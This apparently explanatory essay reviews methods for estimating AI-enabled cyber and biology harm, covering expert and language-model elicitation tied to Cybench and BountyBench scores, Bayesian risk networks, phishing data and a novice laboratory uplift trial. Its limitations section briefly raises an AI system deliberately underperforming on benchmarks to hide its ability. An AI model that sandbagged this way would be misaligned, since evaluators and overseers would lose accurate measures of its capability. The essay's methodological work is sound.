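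For the estimates with AI, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts imagined that a particular task was the hardest an AI system could solve reliably (more than nine times in ten). They then gave a best guess for the factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They discussed their answers and estimated again.

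With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to make 50 such estimates per round for this one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different kinds of security expert. One human expert then checked its estimates for implausible values.

### How a score of 55% becomes one solved task

Most of the factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools depend on Cybench, a benchmark of security puzzles. Its creators recorded how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, and Murray and colleagues use these times to rank the puzzles by difficulty.

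Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 puzzles it attempted, or about 20. The benchmark's online repository contains 42 puzzles, so the researchers assumed that the system would have failed the other five and lowered the score to 20/42, about 48%. They then treated the system as if it had solved only the 20 easiest puzzles.

The experts had considered only a few of the puzzles, so the next step was to round down to the hardest of those within reach. For the language model, which had given estimates for ten puzzles, this was the 19th, which took the fastest team 43 minutes. For the human experts, who had considered only five, it was the 11th, which took 11 minutes.

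This rounding discards most of the information in the score. The human experts' next puzzle was the 24th, so any score from 11/42 to 23/42, or 26% to 55%, gives the same estimate of harm. The adjustment from 55% to 48% therefore has no effect in either version. Elsewhere the paper gives a score of 60% for Claude 4.5, which would have reached the 24th puzzle in both versions.

BountyBench, the other benchmark, requires a stronger assumption. It tests whether AI systems can find, exploit or repair real software flaws, and Murray and colleagues used a language model to help rank 47 of these flaws by difficulty. The best system they knew of had found five, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws. It had found only two of those 14, along with three much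 harder ones.

For the human estimates, the researchers then chose a flaw that is ranked 13th in the text but 16th in the table. If the table is right, they should have chosen the third-easiest flaw under their rule. They describe the procedure as imperfect and note that the published results for newer systems were out of date.

### Results and the effect of who was asked

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised expected harm above the level without AI. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical system that could solve the hardest indicator tasks. No single factor explained the increases across all scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor.

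Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But the way it expressed uncertainty also lowered the averages. For quantities such as damage, the risk model calculates the mean as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6

Suppose the estimate without AI has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a highest value of 21, which gives a mean of 5. If the corresponding values with AI are 1.5, 2.5 and 4, the most likely value rises by a quarter but the mean falls to 2.6. Murray and colleagues report that the language model often replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetric ones, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

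In the one scenario that both estimated, the human experts predicted much larger increases in total harm than the language model, in some cases more than ten times as large. Their probability estimates differed by at most 6% on average. Most of the disagreement was about quantities, such as the number of attackers, where the language model's estimates were up to 70% lower. The gap also appeared for the hypothetical system that solves the hardest tasks, where both sets of estimates were based on the same tasks.

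The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the results can help compare risks and set priorities, but that seems doubtful where a ranking depends on quantities that the two groups estimated very differently.

### Elicitation is not calibration

In the calibrations described so far, a modeller compares a model's output with observed data and rejects parameter values that fit badly. In the AI risk model, the benchmark score is an input. The output is yearly harm, and nobody has compared it with observed harm.

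The researchers combine the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to the ones it affects and each variable has a table of probabilities. Arrows run from the benchmark result to the factors. Entering a result selects one row of the experts' table for each factor but doesn't change the values in the table.

Suppose one expert thinks that an AI system able to solve the 19th puzzle raises the chance of breaking into a network from 60% to 65%, and another thinks it raises it to 90%. Both would accept a Cybench score of 48% as correct, because they disagree about what the score implies. The probability of that score doesn't depend on the entries in the table, so the likelihood is flat for every entry and the estimates come entirely from the prior. Running the benchmark a thousand more times would establish which row to use but wouldn't change either expert's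 estimates in that row.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data connect benchmark scores to changes in the risk factors. They defend expert elicitation by pointing to the nuclear industry, which also uses it where data are scarce. Experts can also know things that no benchmark measures. When discussing ransomware, some experts pointed out that the main barrier for newcomers is gaining the trust of criminal groups, not technical skill. One group had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin.

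Because the experts estimate each factor separately, the model can rank the policies in the opening example, while a model calibrated to total harm cannot. But the ranking is only as good as the experts' judgement. Even if total harm were later measured and matched the forecast, that wouldn't confirm the separate factors. A model that puts the number of attempts five times too high and the chance of success five times too low gets the total right but can still rank the policies wrongly.

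### Limitations and the researchers' replies

Each factor depends on only one benchmark, although several may be relevant. Using two benchmarks with five tasks each would require 25 estimates per factor instead of five. For now, Murray and colleagues try to break factors into parts small enough for one benchmark to cover. They hope to eventually combine several benchmarks into an underlying measure of capability, like the capability scales described earlier.

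Dividing a risk model into smaller parts doesn't help if no benchmark covers those parts. The experts had to use Cybench and BountyBench to estimate how often victims would pay a ransom, although neither benchmark tests negotiation. Some argued that abilities used to rise together, so a system that was good at programming was probably also good at negotiating. They thought newer training methods had weakened that link. If so, an estimate based on older systems could be wrong for newer ones with the same score.

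The researchers also use the same few tasks for every factor that depends on a benchmark. A task involving a web server flaw may be relevant to breaking into a network but not to moving around inside it. The language model sometimes predicted less harm from a system that could solve a harder task, which is inconsistent because that system can also solve all the easier ones. Its estimates may have reflected the task's relevance rather than its difficulty. Murray and colleagues suggest choosing separate tasks for each factor in future.

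Benchmark scores may also understate what a system can do, either because the testers failed to draw out its full ability or because it deliberately underperformed. Such underestimation affects every factor at once. If six probabilities have independent errors of about 10%, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by about 25%. If all six are 10% too low for the same reason, correcting them raises the product by 88%. The researchers propose adding the chance of underestimation to the network and expect it to matter more than any other parameter.

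In one of the checks on their method, the researchers gave an expert 12 probabilities to review, having secretly changed three of them along with the reasons given. The expert objected to all three. This shows that a reviewer can catch planted errors, but not how accurate the other nine probabilities were.

A stronger check would be to publish predictions before an uplift study, in which people attempt a task with or without AI. Murray and colleagues say they hope to do this for cybersecurity. The results would provide a likelihood for each prediction, which the benchmark score could not. Suppose one expert predicts that 33% of participants with AI will succeed at some step, and another predicts 60%. If 55 out of 100 succeed, that result is about 16,000 times as probable under the second prediction.

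Trials can't test every factor, because nobody can run a realistic trial with a state's best hackers, and a trial can only use AI systems that exist. The researchers also hope to use records of real attacks. One of their models predicts a large rise in attacks per ransomware group once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to see that rise. But AI systems and criminal methods are changing at the same time, so it will be hard to attribute a rise in attacks to a particular level of capability.

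### Updating the experts' estimates

AI companies often use capability thresholds to decide when a system needs more safeguards. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that most of these are yes-or-no limits with vague wording, such as "meaningful" or "significant" help to attackers. They propose thresholds based on the probability of harm, calculated with a Bayesian network. They think no single benchmark is enough to decide whether a system has crossed a threshold.

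Unlike the December papers, the proposal includes a way to revise the experts' tables. Each expert estimate is treated as a number of imaginary observations, which depends on how confident the expert is, and real observations are then added. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of an attack at 30%, with a weight of 20 observations, equivalent to six successes and 14 failures. If field data then show 30 successes in 50 attempts, the new estimate is 36/70, or 51%. With a weight of 200, it would be 90/250, or 36%.

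This works only if the data measure the factor itself. For incomplete data, Jackson and colleagues suggest expectation maximisation, an algorithm that searches for the parameter values that make the data most probable. But if the records contain only successful attacks, the algorithm cannot distinguish the two opening cases.

Phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal information or money, is a more promising case because researchers can measure some factors separately. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on a link in messages from an automated AI system, about the same as for messages by human experts. The rate for ordinary phishing messages was 12%. In an earlier modelling study, AI matched human experts, at a rate of 30%, only under optimistic assumptions about its capabilities. The experiment replaced that assumed rate with a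 measured one, which was higher.

They also report that an industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. These counts help estimate the number of attempts, but they don't show how much of the increase AI caused.

Jackson and colleagues have not built a complete network, so nobody can yet compare its predictions with events. One of the tests they suggest for a complete network is to enter only what people knew before a major incident and see whether it would have predicted the incident. Their examples include a 2025 espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Passing such a test would be weaker evidence than a correct prediction published in advance, because the builders would already know which incidents to expect.

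### A laboratory trial with novices

The best direct measurement of uplift so far comes from biology, where a common concern is that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI systems. Together, the tasks represented the process of producing a virus from its genetic material.

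The main outcome was completing the whole workflow. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) did so. With so few successes, the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's is very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial is compatible with AI making completion much less likely or almost three times as likely.

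The researchers also pooled the results of the individual tasks, which far more people completed than the workflow. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate can be above 1 even though the AI group completed the workflow slightly less often, because it measures success on individual tasks. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, and it assumes that the effects on different tasks are related.

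A risk model that assumed a fivefold uplift for novices using mid-2025 systems on such tasks would be hard to reconcile with these results. The results are still compatible with a modest uplift per task, which can become large over a sequence of tasks. If the same ratio applied to each of three steps, and no probability reached 100%, an uplift of 1.4 per step would make the whole sequence 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The ends of the interval, 0.74 and 2.62, would multiply the chance of success by 0.4 and 18. The trial's completion rates make the top of that range implausible, which is a good reason for a risk model to use both the completion rates and the uplift estimate.

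In the formula for expected harm, the trial constrains only part of the chance of success. It doesn't measure how many people would try to make a virus, whether they could obtain the materials, how much damage they would do, or how much AI helps trained biologists.

The systems in the trial are more than a year old, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 systems seems to have appeared. To apply the result to a newer system, one has to assume how uplift changes with capability. Suppose the logarithm of uplift is a + bs, where s is a benchmark score. A trial at one level of capability determines the value of a + bs only at that level, which leaves b unknown. Estimating b requires a second trial with the same tasks and similar participants but more capable systems.

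That trial would also need more people if its main outcome were again completion of the whole workflow. If 6.6% of the internet group completed it, each group would need about 320 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. A trial that measured success on each step would need fewer participants and would provide the probabilities that a risk model multiplies together.
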